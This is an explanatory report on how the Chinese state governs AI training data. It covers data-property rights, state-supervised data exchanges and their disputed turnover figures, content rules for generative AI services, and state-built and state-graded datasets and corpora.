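# State data exchanges and government control of AI training data in China, compared with licensing and opt-out rules elsewhere

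## What training data is and how the Chinese state governs it

Training data is the text, images, audio and other material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns, and all the training data for one model is its corpus. In the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and India, disputes over training data are mostly about whether a developer may copy a copyrighted work without the rights holder's permission. Chinese developers face copyright questions too, but the Chinese state also founds and supervises data marketplaces, sponsors datasets made for AI, and sets rules on the contents of a corpus that a company must meet before it can open a chatbot to the public.

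### How data shapes a model's answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a huge quantity of text through the program and have it predict each next fragment. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with the emphasis and stock phrases of its sources. If nearly every passage about an event describes it in the same terms, the model becomes likely to use those terms too, without anyone writing a rule about the event.

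Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. Developers write sample questions with the answers they want, or ask people to rank several answers to the same question, and then train the model further on the results. A model usually acquires its manner of responding at this stage, and developers can also teach it to decline certain requests.

An output filter is software separate from the model that checks the user's question or the model's reply, perhaps against a list of words, and blocks or replaces what it catches. A company can change its filter within hours without changing the model's parameters. If the company releases the model for download, the filter remains on its servers, but the downloaded parameters still carry the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

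Most corpora mix several sources. Much of the data comes from web crawls, in which automated programs copy public pages. Developers add open datasets published by others, data they buy or license, their own users' conversations, and text generated by other models. Chinese standard-setters sort datasets by how much specialist knowledge they contain and how sensitive they are. In *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, Hoffman (2026) describes a classification from August 2025 that runs from encyclopedias and internet platforms, through academic papers, industry reports and official documents, to records from organisations' internal business systems, which are classed as highly sensitive.

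Those internal records explain much of the Chinese government's interest in a data market. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, says in *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) that leading AI developers have largely exhausted the open web. Industrial records, paywalled databases and readings from machines and sensors remain scarce. "Exhausted" means that every competitor already has the same public text. Developers still train on that text, and it may well matter more than any factory's records for a model's answers about politics or history.

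### Data as a factor of production

Economists call the basic inputs of an economy, such as land, labour and capital, factors of production. Chinese leaders added data to the list gradually. The five-year plan of March 2016 defined it as a "basic strategic resource". Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, called data a new production factor in December 2017, and a Party plenum placed it beside land, labour, capital and technology in October 2019 (He and Arcesati, *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data*, 2023). The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, formally added it in a guideline in April 2020. According to a summary by the official news agency, Xinhua, the guideline's aims include faster development of a data market, and better pricing mechanisms and trading platforms for production factors in general (*China unveils guideline on improving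 market-based allocation of production factors*, 2020).

Data is an unusual factor of production because using it does not deplete it. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, made this point to the Xinhua reporter Pan (2022) in *构建数据基础制度 更好发挥数据要素作用*, adding that anyone can copy data without limit at close to zero cost, which strains property and exchange rules written for other goods. There was also a practical complaint about access to data. In 2016 the then premier, Li Keqiang, said that government bodies held more than 80 percent of the country's information and data resources. According to He and Arcesati, the leadership regards hoarding by ministries, state-owned enterprises and private firms as a market failure, and the state as the proper broker to correct it.

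The government gave itself powers to oversee the data market before opening it. The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021, alongside older rules on cybersecurity and a new law on personal information. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), from a Stanford University project, shows how closely the law ties trade to security. Article 19 commits the state to cultivating a market in data. Under Article 21, officials grade data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered or misused it, with the strictest handling for "core national data". Article 33 requires data brokers to have the seller explain where the data came from, to verify the identity of both parties and to keep records of the deal. Brokers who don't comply risk a fine of up to ten times the unlawful gains.

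Article 35 obliges organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies obtain data for national security or criminal investigations. Hoffman describes this as a duty to provide data on demand, and applies it to the data exchanges. That description is slightly stronger than the article's wording, since these bodies must first go through "strict approval procedures". But the article does not mention a court, and a company that refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

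### Rights to hold, use and market data

In December 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council published their *Opinions* on constructing a basic system for data (2022), the policy that still organises the field. It has twenty articles and is usually called the Data Twenty Articles. It is a policy statement, not a statute, and many of its verbs are "explore", "promote" and "encourage". It provides for trading on and off official exchanges, a list of data that nobody may trade, and caution over sales of raw data. Under the policy, government data should reach the public mainly as finished products and services, while the raw records stay where they are.

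The policy's best-known idea is to split property in data into three rights: to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to market data products. It deliberately assigns no overall owner. The planning official whom Pan interviewed said the drafters had played down ownership and stressed the right to use.

For more than three years the split remained a principle without national working rules. The National Data Administration, a government agency dating from 2023, put out draft registration rules in April 2026 and issued the final text in July. The National Data Administration's *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), its trial guidelines on registering data property rights, give each right a definition:

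- The right to hold covers keeping lawfully obtained data, or having someone else keep it.
- The right to use covers processing, combining and analysing data to improve a business or to make new data from it.
- The right to operate, the guidelines' term for marketing, covers supplying data to others, free or for payment, by transfer, by licence, as an investment in kind or as security for a debt.

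Training a model would seem to fall under the right to use, although the definition does not name it.

Suppose a call centre lawfully records its conversations and lets a speech-technology company transcribe and label them. Leaving aside the callers' privacy, the call centre can register all three rights in the recordings. The speech company can register all three rights in the labelled set if the contract gives it a right of use and its work substantially changes the data and markedly raises its value. If it only processes the recordings on the call centre's behalf, it can normally register nothing. The guidelines also allow several parties to hold the same right in the same data at once, so neither company is an owner in the ordinary sense of someone who can exclude everyone else.

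The guidelines also cover web crawling. A company that gathers public data with automated programs may register rights to hold and use it if the company did not break into a network, disrupt a service, bypass effective technical protections or harm anyone's lawful interests. It may register the right to market a product made from that data only if the product does not substantially replace what the original site offers.

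Registration is voluntary, generally lasts no more than five years, and produces a certificate. The certificate's weight in court is less clear. According to China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026), the April draft proposed no new enforcement right. The best evidence so far comes from a parallel scheme run by China's intellectual property office, which Huang, Fan and Song examine in *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026). In one of their cases, the company DataTang had registered a 1,505-hour corpus of recorded speech, and a Shanghai firm copied about 200 hours of it and displayed them on its own website. DataTang won 100,000 yuan, roughly $15,000. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court treated the certificate as initial evidence that DataTang had obtained the data lawfully and had a legitimate interest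 in it, but did not find that DataTang owned the recordings. The court based liability on the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, partly because the defendant had broken the non-commercial terms on which DataTang had released those 200 hours.

### The two regulators

The National Data Administration, the agency behind the guidelines, has existed only since 2023. The reorganisation plan of that March, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), placed it under the planning commission. The agency took over planning for the country's digitalisation and the sharing of information resources between departments from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also took over the national big data strategy and the building of the data market from the planning commission itself. The plan left data security arrangements largely unchanged, and He and Arcesati judged that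 the Cyberspace Administration remained "firmly in charge" of security and data protection.

Roughly, then, the National Data Administration promotes the supply and trade of data, and the Cyberspace Administration polices content. The National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024) aims to double the scale of data trading by the end of 2026 and to build high-quality corpora from scientific data and literature for training large AI models. The plan sets goals and does not establish that any particular corpus was used to train any particular model.

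The two agencies also work together. The Cyberspace Administration was one of 16 other bodies that issued the action plan with the data agency. Efforts to promote the supply of data also include content rules. According to Hoffman, the official quality standards for AI datasets exclude content that violates "socialist core values", the Party's list of approved civic values such as patriotism and harmony.

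The main rules on content are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other central government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to research or to tools that a company does not offer to the public. Article 4 requires services to uphold the core socialist values and bars, among other things, content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image.

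Article 7 covers the data used in both pretraining and what the English translation calls "optimization training". Providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, must not infringe intellectual property, and must have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make training data more true, accurate, objective and diverse. If a provider finds illegal content in a model's output, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model by further training and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator (Article 17). Inspectors may ask any provider to explain the sources and types of its training data and its labelling rules (Article 19).

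### Four kinds of control

The Chinese state can influence a corpus in four ways, which differ in who acts and in how much choice the developer has.

The state can supply data. Ministries, state-owned enterprises and research institutes build datasets or open existing records, and Article 6 of the Interim Measures encourages public platforms for training data. Developers can usually decline this data, so its effect on models depends on how many developers use it and what share of their training corpora it makes up.

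The state controls the data trade through the conditions of sale. Officials decide which grades of data may circulate, and the exchanges verify the participants and log the deals. This lets the authorities see who holds which data and gives honest buyers some proof of origin. These controls need not change the data itself, and they do not apply to material that a developer crawls from the web.

Before a developer opens a service to the Chinese public, it has to screen its training data for prohibited material and remove what it finds. A national standard gives the working details, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers it in English as *Cybersecurity Technology*.

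The state also shapes the public text that everyone draws on. Censors remove pages, and propaganda officials script or select news for many outlets to carry. In the early 2020s, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the authorities also cancelled official economic series and banned private estimates that painted an unflattering picture. All this happens before any developer collects data, and it requires no rule about AI. It can also affect a foreign company that has never dealt with a Chinese regulator, if its crawler copies Chinese pages. The crawler saves an article and its address, but often nothing on the page shows whether the newspaper's own reporters wrote the text or a government office supplied it.

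## Buying training data through a state-supervised exchange

A developer that buys a dataset on a Chinese data exchange gets a named seller, a lawyer's opinion on where the data came from, and a record of the sale, none of which a web crawl can provide. Local governments founded or took over most of these marketplaces, and several of the largest opened in 2021 and 2022. The exchanges sell many kinds of data, much of it useless for training a chatbot. Procedures vary by city, but most purchases follow similar steps.

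### How a purchase works

In 2023 the Shanxi Data Trading Platform, which specialises in AI data, listed a corpus suitable for building a voice assistant for drivers who do not speak standard Mandarin. It contained recordings of 5,300 people talking to their cars in Cantonese, Sichuanese and Mandarin with a Taiwanese accent. The speakers were aged 20 to 50, and half were women. The corpus was among 381 products that He and Arcesati found on the platform, 261 of which related to AI.

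The buyer first has to register, which on most exchanges requires a corporate entity and a designated legal representative. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission considers this a modest demand by the standards of Chinese data regulation.

The seller has more to do than the buyer. On the Shanghai Data Exchange, it must define the data precisely and complete compliance and quality assessments, according to Conventus Law's *China – Monetising Data*. The exchange reviews the documents before it allows trading. Outside firms often carry out these assessments. When Shenzhen Weiyan Tech, an AI infrastructure company, put its data products on the Shenzhen Data Exchange, a law firm supplied a legal opinion and a due diligence report, and a local standards institute assessed the quality of the data and the protection of intellectual property. A third organisation assessed the products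 as financial assets.

Personal information is the hardest part of the review. A seller must get each person's separate consent to share it, after telling them who will receive it and how it will be processed. Anonymised data is exempt, but Conventus Law notes that the law in effect requires irreversible de-identification, which can ruin a dataset's practical value. This is a serious problem for a corpus of 5,300 voices. He and Arcesati found that these demands had in effect kept personal data off the exchanges. They knew of one exception, in Guiyang, where a recruitment platform sold job seekers' CVs with the identifying details hidden and gave the job seekers a share of the revenue.

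The exchange also reviews how the data will be used. The best-documented review concerns ChinaScope, a company that turns news text from hundreds of Chinese outlets into machine-readable data about companies. A foreign hedge fund bought access through the Shenzhen exchange for 5 million yuan. ChinaScope had to describe the product, the buyer and the intended use, and attach any government approvals. After a law firm gave its opinion, the exchange itself checked whether the deal was lawful, justified and necessary, how sensitive the data was, and whether the transfer could harm national security or the public interest. A Chinese AI company would probably face a less strict review, because exports get closer scrutiny than domestic sales. But the Beijing exchange also reviewed the intended use in a domestic deal for driving video.

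Once the product has passed, the exchange lists it with a description, its possible uses and the terms for bidding. The seller proposes a price, and the exchange or an outside agency may set a reference price. An official at the state planning commission's price-monitoring centre has recommended pricing raw datasets by production cost and finished products by expected income. In practice, pricing varies. Arcesati and He found marked prices on most Guiyang products, while the Shenzhen exchange listed its prices as "negotiable". The price of the Shanxi speech corpus was also negotiable. On the same platform, a service that compares two photographs of faces cost between 3,000 and 19,000 yuan a month, depending on how many queries per second the customer wanted.

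The contract must specify the purpose and scope of use, the confidentiality terms, and who owns anything derived from the data. Ownership matters to a model developer because a seller could argue that a trained model is derived from the data. In April 2025 the National Data Administration published draft contract templates for supplying data, processing it for someone else, developing it jointly, and acting as an intermediary.

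The seller can deliver files or open an application programming interface (API), through which the buyer's software requests data as needed. The official June 2026 plan for industry datasets, which Hoffman analyses, encourages exchanges to move from basic data packages to API calls. An API suits a bank that checks one borrower at a time, but pretraining requires the text itself in bulk, so a developer would need either the files or an API that releases whole records. Some exchanges are also testing methods that let a buyer compute on data without seeing it, including federated learning, which trains a model on several datasets without gathering them in one place.

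After delivery, the exchange keeps a record of the deal. He and Arcesati write that the aim is to make every traded product traceable to its source, past transfers, controller and buyer, and that some exchanges use blockchain certificates for this. The record is good evidence of a sale but much weaker evidence of what the buyer did with the data afterwards, because a buyer who holds the files can copy them or train on them without the exchange's knowledge.

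### From Guiyang to a national network

Hoffman dates the first exchange, in the south-western city of Guiyang, to 2014, while the Commission, like He and Arcesati, gives 2015. Dozens of others followed, and most failed. The Guiyang exchange had a target of 20 billion yuan in annual trade but handled less than 5 million in 2020. He and Arcesati call the platforms of this period "empty shells". They had no accepted way to price data or define rights to it, few links to auditors or arbitrators, and no data security law to work under. By contrast, researchers at Peking University estimated that the black market for data would reach 150 billion yuan in 2021.

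The second wave began that year with new exchanges in Shanghai and Beijing, followed in 2022 by Shenzhen and Guangzhou. State investors own all or most of each new exchange, and the state took full ownership of the Guiyang exchange, which had been under private control. Most exchanges also stopped relying on commissions and turned to membership fees and paid services. Profits remained scarce, but government capital allowed the exchanges to operate without them for a while. The Zhengzhou and Shanghai exchanges describe themselves as quasi-public services that do not aim for profit.

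In May 2024, 24 exchanges agreed to align their naming conventions, transaction procedures and security measures, and to make their marketplaces work together. By January 2025, 39 exchanges were operating with products on offer, according to CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* (2025). The government has since stopped treating exchanges as the only proper place to trade data. The National Data Administration's *National Data Work Conference Calls for Accelerated Cultivation of Three Types* (2026) lists them as one of three kinds of institution for circulating data, alongside platform companies and data service firms.

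Local exchanges and governments also experimented with ways to register data rights. The Guiyang exchange issued separate certificates for holding, processing and marketing data. The Shenzhen exchange published detailed registration rules in July 2023. Shanghai registered data products, Guangdong registered data assets, and Jiangxi used notaries. The trial guidelines of July 2026 added national rules for registration, under which reviewers examine how an applicant collected or processed the data.

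That review matters because most earlier registrars checked only whether an application was complete and in the right format, according to Zhang and Tian (2026) in *数据要素价值实现的平台范式、潜在风险与治理规制*. Verifying the whole chain of rights would have cost too much, so any defects surfaced later, in disputes. Zhang and Tian work at the State Information Center, a research body under the planning commission, and wrote before the guidelines came out. Their objection may still apply if reviewers rely only on documents the applicant supplies. A developer who buys a registered corpus has some evidence, but no guarantee, of its lawful origin. That evidence helps with the paperwork for a public AI service.

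### How much the exchanges trade

The Commission reports that the share of data transactions passing through official exchanges, or registered with them, rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024. He and Arcesati cite an official figure of 2 percent for 2021. The growth looks large from either starting figure, but the Commission's share includes transactions that were only registered with an exchange, so it may overstate how much trading the exchanges handle.

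The 20 percent probably comes from figures that Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, gave in January 2025. According to CTILS, Liu expected data trade for 2024 to exceed 160 billion yuan, up by more than 30 percent, and trade on the exchanges to exceed 30 billion yuan, roughly double the year before. 30 billion is about 19 percent of 160 billion. But the 30 billion includes registered transactions, which two companies can agree privately and register with an exchange afterwards. *2024年全国数据市场交易规模超1600亿元* (Tang, 2025), an April report for the official news agency, repeats the total and the doubling but doesn't mention that registered transactions are included.

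The turnover of individual exchanges appears inconsistent with the 20 percent share, partly because the figures are for different years. Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing, the four largest exchanges, together reported 10.1 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) for 2023. That is about 5 percent of the annual market, which the Commission cites estimates of more than 200 billion for. If trade on the exchanges doubled to 30 billion in 2024, it was about 15 billion in 2023, in a total market of perhaps 120 billion. The four exchanges would then account for two-thirds of all exchange trade, which is plausible, and exchanges as a whole for about 12 percent of the market.

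So the official figures roughly agree with one another. They do not agree with the count that Zhang and Tian compiled:

| Exchange | Turnover in 2023 (Commission) | Cumulative to mid-2024 (Commission) | Cumulative to end of 2025 (Zhang and Tian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiyang | 2 billion yuan | 5 billion | under 2 billion |
| Shenzhen | 5 billion | not given | about 1.5 billion |
| Shanghai | 1.1 billion | 2.5 billion | about 2 billion |
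| Beijing | 2 billion | 4.5 billion | about 1.5 billion |

Zhang and Tian put the cumulative total for all exchanges in the country at 10 to 20 billion yuan. Officials claim more than that for 2024 alone. The gap is widest in Beijing, where the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025) gives a total more than six times Zhang and Tian's figure for Beijing, even though it covers a period ending a year earlier. A cumulative total cannot shrink, so either the two sets of figures count different things or one of them is wrong.

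Zhang and Tian say only that they drew on "relevant materials", so their lower figures shouldn't be trusted automatically. But there are good reasons to doubt the higher ones. The Commission warns that exchanges publish little detail, that sources often confuse annual with cumulative totals, and that some totals may include deals that were merely registered. Fu and Zheng (2025), in *Why Have "On-Exchange" Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?*, report that some exchanges inflate their figures by "transferring" or "padding" transactions. Exchanges also sell more than data. Shenzhen's rules allow trading in data services and software tools, so turnover there can include work such as cleaning or labelling.

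Registering a dataset can help a company financially even if no AI developer ever uses it. Since January 2024 Chinese accounting rules have let companies record data as an asset, and according to Conventus Law they often register with an exchange to show that the asset is genuine. Registration can also help them borrow. Weiyan Tech obtained an unsecured loan of 10 million yuan based on its listed products, and a Wuhan company that analyses information about books borrowed 100 million yuan against its registered data. In June 2026 the authorities stopped approving new securities backed by data assets, partly because local government borrowing companies were using them to get round debt limits.

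Twenty percent is best read as an upper limit. Exchanges matched buyers and sellers in a smaller share of trade, but the published figures do not show how much smaller.

### Why most companies deal directly

Companies that trade data mostly do so under private contracts, partly because the exchanges often have little worth buying. The Commission describes the datasets on local exchanges as often duplicative and of low quality. Because the exchanges have few sales, few sellers build a reputation there, and buyers have little reason to trust a seller they don't know.

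Zhang and Tian explain the problem through transaction costs, which are the costs of making and enforcing a deal, separate from the price of the goods. A seller must audit the whole history of its data to prove that it has clean title, and for a small company making a single sale, the audit can cost more than the sale brings in. The buyer can't judge what the data is worth without examining it, but after examining it may no longer need to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. An exchange can certify that a dataset is lawful and has few missing values, but not that it will improve a particular model. The parties then have to negotiate a price without knowing what the data is worth, and after delivery neither can easily check whether the other is keeping to the contract.

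Satellite images are much easier to trade than a large text corpus. Their resolution and spectral bands can be measured in advance, one operator usually owns them outright, and customers often buy access through an interface while the seller keeps the originals. The trade in these images flourishes without a general-purpose exchange. A large text corpus has thousands of rights holders, and its value depends on what data the developer already has.

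Zhang and Tian conclude that big internet platforms do better by using data within their own businesses and sharing the proceeds. A restaurant on the delivery platform Meituan, for example, gets marketing tools built on its order data instead of selling the data, and Meituan takes a share of the extra business. The arrangement avoids most of the costs of a sale, but it doesn't help an outside AI developer who needs the data. Zhang and Tian also acknowledge the risk of monopoly.

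The owners of the best data also have reasons to keep it. The Commission found that large private technology companies regard their data as a competitive advantage and distrust the services of state-run exchanges, especially since the government began its crackdown on the sector in 2020. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises have been more willing to take part, and as of 2023 they had supplied most of the data sold in Guiyang. He and Arcesati suspect that officials coordinated many of the deals that exchanges present as successes. Weiyan Tech's loan, for example, followed instructions from the Shenzhen government and its financial supervisors.

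Demand is also narrow. Qiu (2026) reports in *我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* that only 11.65 percent of the companies sampled in an official survey for 2025 had ever bought data. Leading platform companies and enterprises under the central government spent on average 60 times as much on data as the others did. Buyers of that size have their own lawyers and engineers and can approach a supplier directly. A developer that needs labelled speech, for example, can order it from DataTang, the company from the court case over copied recordings. Fu and Zheng write that the exchanges depend on data trading, which does not necessarily have to go through them.

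### Exchange data and Chinese language models

There is little evidence that leading Chinese language models were trained on data bought on an exchange. Neither the Commission's study nor Zhang and Tian's article names such a model or connects an exchange to the developers of the well-known DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi models. The AI deals that He and Arcesati describe involve speech, faces and driving video, and their 2023 paper predates most of today's models.

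One of those deals shows how loosely the phrase "training data transaction" can apply. In February 2022 the self-driving company Holomatic and the data company Speechocean signed an agreement at the Beijing exchange, which had introduced them and checked the source and intended use of the data. Holomatic's engineers recorded video of roads as they drove, removed sensitive details and sent the video to Speechocean, which labelled more than 100,000 frames and sent them back. The data was used for training, but Holomatic had collected it itself and obtained only the labelling from Speechocean.

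The exchanges do list text suitable for a language model. On the Shanghai exchange's international board, which opened in April 2023, the sellers included the China National Publications Import and Export Company, which supplies statistics, patents and encyclopedic material. The Beijing exchange gave priority to AI training data because most of the country's large-model companies are in the city, and by the end of 2024 it had leased about 300 high-quality datasets, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Neither account names a model that used the material. Nationally, the main uses for listed products in January 2025 were finance and taxation, marketing, transport, smart cities and credit services, according to CTILS. Some of this data, such as the electricity bills a bank can use to judge a company's creditworthiness, would be of little use for training a chatbot.

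According to the national survey that Qiu reports, AI training and running finished models used 199.48 exabytes of data in 2025 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), of which a little under half went into training. These figures do not separate purchased data from crawled, synthetic or in-house data, so they do not settle the matter either.

A stronger case would need a document that names both the dataset and the model, such as a developer's technical report, a seller's announcement or the exchange's own record. The lack of such a document is only weak evidence that no purchase took place, because contracts may be confidential and developers have commercial reasons not to disclose their sources. The Chinese authorities can find out more than the public can, because a provider must explain its data sources to inspectors who ask but need not publish the explanation.

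### What the state can see

An official can learn from an exchange's files who sold a dataset, who bought it, what it contains, where it came from and what the buyer planned to do with it. The state usually owns the exchange, and Hoffman points out that the exchange also falls under the Data Security Law's duty to cooperate. Arcesati and Groenewegen-Lau list exchanges among the ways the government has strengthened its control over data flows and its view of them. The Data Twenty Articles openly state this aim, calling for "dynamic management of the whole process of data circulation" in CSET's translation.

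It is less clear how much an exchange adds to the state's power, because the duty to cooperate applies to organisations generally, so investigators could also demand the records of a private deal. But they would first have to know that the deal existed. With an exchange, they can use its index of sellers, products and buyers to make targeted demands more quickly and easily. If the data passes through the exchange's own servers, or stays on them, the exchange may hold the content as well as the paperwork, and API delivery can leave a log of each request. Hoffman bases her argument on the law and the design of the exchanges, and she does not describe a case in which police or state security used an exchange's records.

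The commercial case for exchanges rests on the same records. Arcesati's *China activates data in the national interest* describes state-backed marketplaces as a way to bring legal certainty to a chaotic market. In July 2022, for example, a hacker offered the personal details of a billion Chinese residents, apparently from a Shanghai police database, for ten bitcoins. Honest buyers have good reason to want a verified seller and a document trail, and a company that has paid for a dataset will want proof of its rights if a competitor copies it. The Data Security Law already requires private brokers to keep much the same records, so a state-owned exchange mainly adds official backing. That may reassure a provincial bank but deter a technology company that remembers the crackdown.

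Exchange logs give the state only a limited view of the data used to train language models. They do not cover web crawls, a company's own user data, or unregistered private purchases. Officials would learn more about a chatbot's training data by asking its developer.

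## Using datasets that the state builds, grades or publishes

The Chinese state supervises the sale of other people's data and also produces its own training data. A national committee decides how to grade the datasets, and several official or state-backed bodies have published large collections of Chinese text. Most of the data is meant for industry and science. The text collections are a tiny share of the volume, but they are the most likely to affect what a chatbot says about China.

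### The June 2026 plan for industry datasets

On 3 June 2026 the National Data Administration issued a plan for high-quality datasets in 19 sectors. According to Hoffman, the sectors include scientific research, manufacturing, healthcare, e-commerce, weather services and public security. The plan adds five "innovation areas": the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), robots and other embodied AI, self-driving vehicles, ocean technology and biomanufacturing.

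CSET has translated the April draft, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026), which had 18 sectors. The nineteenth, added later, is social credit, the government's system of records on whether companies and individuals obey the law and pay their debts. Hoffman expects the datasets to make social credit and policing more effective because agencies will share more of their data. Models trained on these records would mainly serve officials, and the records would not have to be used in a public chatbot.

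The plan's targets for the end of 2028 have no numbers, so the National Data Administration could declare success at almost any level of output. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) lists the targets as "a range of" datasets proven in real use, some model applications, a group of leading data companies and skilled workers, and a set of tools and standards.

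The draft describes AI as moving from dialogue towards making decisions and acting in the physical world, and calls for video, three-dimensional scans, sensor readings and scientific data alongside text and code. Where real data is scarce or expensive, the draft allows dataset builders to use simulations and text generated by other models.

The draft has a separate chapter on labelling, under which software labels data first and people correct it. Certified experts label the specialist material for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. Seven pilot cities already employ about 140,000 people in labelling, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Whoever certifies the experts could have some influence over fine-tuning data, though the draft presents the scheme as a way to get professional knowledge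 into models and does not mention politics.

### A catalogue of datasets

The National Dataset Management Service Platform opened for a trial period on 29 April 2026. A research institute under the National Data Administration built and runs it. Dataset builders can publish their work there and have its quality evaluated, and users can search for what they need. Officials can manage the catalogue and monitor which datasets are under construction.

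The government calls this arrangement "physically distributed but logically centralized", a phrase that dates from a 2015 plan for sharing data between departments. The data stays with the hospital or ministry that holds it, and the centre keeps the index. The functions Hoffman lists for the platform are mostly those of a catalogue, and the April draft refers to connecting "dataset catalogs and supply and demand". Officials can use a catalogue to find out where the data is and who is responsible for it. Hoffman writes that the platform is intended to aggregate data from across government for AI training, but a developer would still have to get the data from the holder to train a model.

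Li, Feng and Huang (2025) had proposed a more ambitious national platform in *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”*, published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its central office would also keep only an index for the regional platforms, but it would take in data directly from ministries and central state-owned enterprises. They also wanted technology to intercept and modify "toxic" data, whereas none of the functions Hoffman lists involves modifying data.

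### How officials grade a dataset

In August 2025 a national standards committee on data, known as TC609, issued technical documents on how to build, format, classify and evaluate high-quality datasets. To qualify, a dataset must have gone through collection and processing, be ready for direct use in training, and improve a model's performance. The documents describe quality in five dimensions:

- "large" scale
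- "robust" security
- "correct" viewpoint
- "good" results
- "wide" application

Data engineers anywhere would recognise most of this list, except the "correct" viewpoint, which matters for news, history or law but has little bearing on turbine readings. The compliance clause bars violations of socialist core values, discriminatory content, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. It is much shorter than the list of prohibited content that applies to a public chatbot's corpus.

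The compliance clause requires builders to leave out certain content, but it does not require anyone to add patriotic material. In *人工智能就绪的公共语料库*, Zheng and Yang (2026), two Fudan University researchers, find that Chinese and foreign quality standards likewise handle values mostly by filtering out bad content. They would like public corpora to promote the public interest actively. A demand for a "correct" viewpoint leaves room for such promotion, but the compliance clause does not require it.

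The committee's documents also classify data into three tiers, from encyclopedias to organisations' internal records. A language model's pretraining corpus would draw mainly on the two less sensitive tiers, general knowledge and industry general knowledge, but much of the plan for industry datasets concerns internal records.

A guide for dataset builders came out the same month. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that six state-affiliated institutes compiled it under the data agency's guidance. It divides the work into six steps: defining the need, planning, collecting, preprocessing, labelling and validating with a model. The April 2026 draft plan also pairs data checks with results from actual models, and proposes that a dataset need only be evaluated once for its grade to be recognised nationwide.

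It is doubtful that everyone applies the grades in the same way. In September 2025, a month after the standards appeared, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute's *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (2025) described the concept of a high-quality industrial dataset as still unclear and the grading standards as incomplete. The institute is a state body and industry is one of the plan's biggest sectors, so the report is a reason for caution with the national totals, which count datasets from many sectors under the same label.

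### Official totals and how little of them is text

The government has announced the number of high-quality datasets several times. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| Date | Datasets | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 petabytes |
| End of 2025 | over 100,000 | not given |
| End of March 2026 | not given | about 980 petabytes at most |
| End of June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 petabytes |

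The first count comes from the data agency's guide and the last from Xinhua. The agency's head, Liu Liehong, gave the figure for the end of 2025 at a press conference reported by the World Internet Conference (2026). The volume for March 2026 is calculated from Xinhua's statement that the total grew by more than 60 percent in the following quarter.

The number of datasets and their total volume grew at different times. The number nearly tripled in the second half of 2025, then rose by only about a fifth in six months, while the volume grew by almost 600 petabytes in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The new datasets may have been far larger than the old ones, or organisations may have expanded existing datasets or reported collections they had held for years. It is unclear from the announcements which of these explains the growth, or how officials avoid counting the same data twice.

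Text cannot account for much of the official total of 1,565 petabytes. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from the end of 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Li, Feng and Huang. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 0.06 petabytes, so the official total is some 26,000 times larger. Xinhua puts the total at 547 times the digital resources of the National Library of China. Video, medical scans, satellite images and machine readings can easily fill that much space.

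The announcements don't break the total down by type of data, so it is almost useless for estimating how much text the state can offer. If a thousandth of the total were text, that would be 26 times DeepSeek-V3's corpus, but if the share were one part in 100,000, it would be about a quarter of that corpus.

Some official text is also unsuitable for a language model. Zheng and Yang point out that the government data released in the past consisted mostly of tables, without the context and reasoning of the original documents. Many other documents are still on paper. They also distinguish between a corpus, whose breadth lets a model learn language and general knowledge, and a task dataset, whose labelled examples train a model in a particular skill. Official totals mix the two, so a hospital's labelled scans and a library of essays would each count as one dataset.

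### Text corpora that developers can obtain

On 20 December 2023, a committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association released the first batch of a Chinese "basic corpus" for large models (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*). The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* says the committee belongs to the Cyberspace Administration, and reports that users could download the corpus from the regulator's website after registering and proving their identity. The corpus contained 50 billion tokens in 100 million items, an average of about 500 tokens each, or the length of a short news report.

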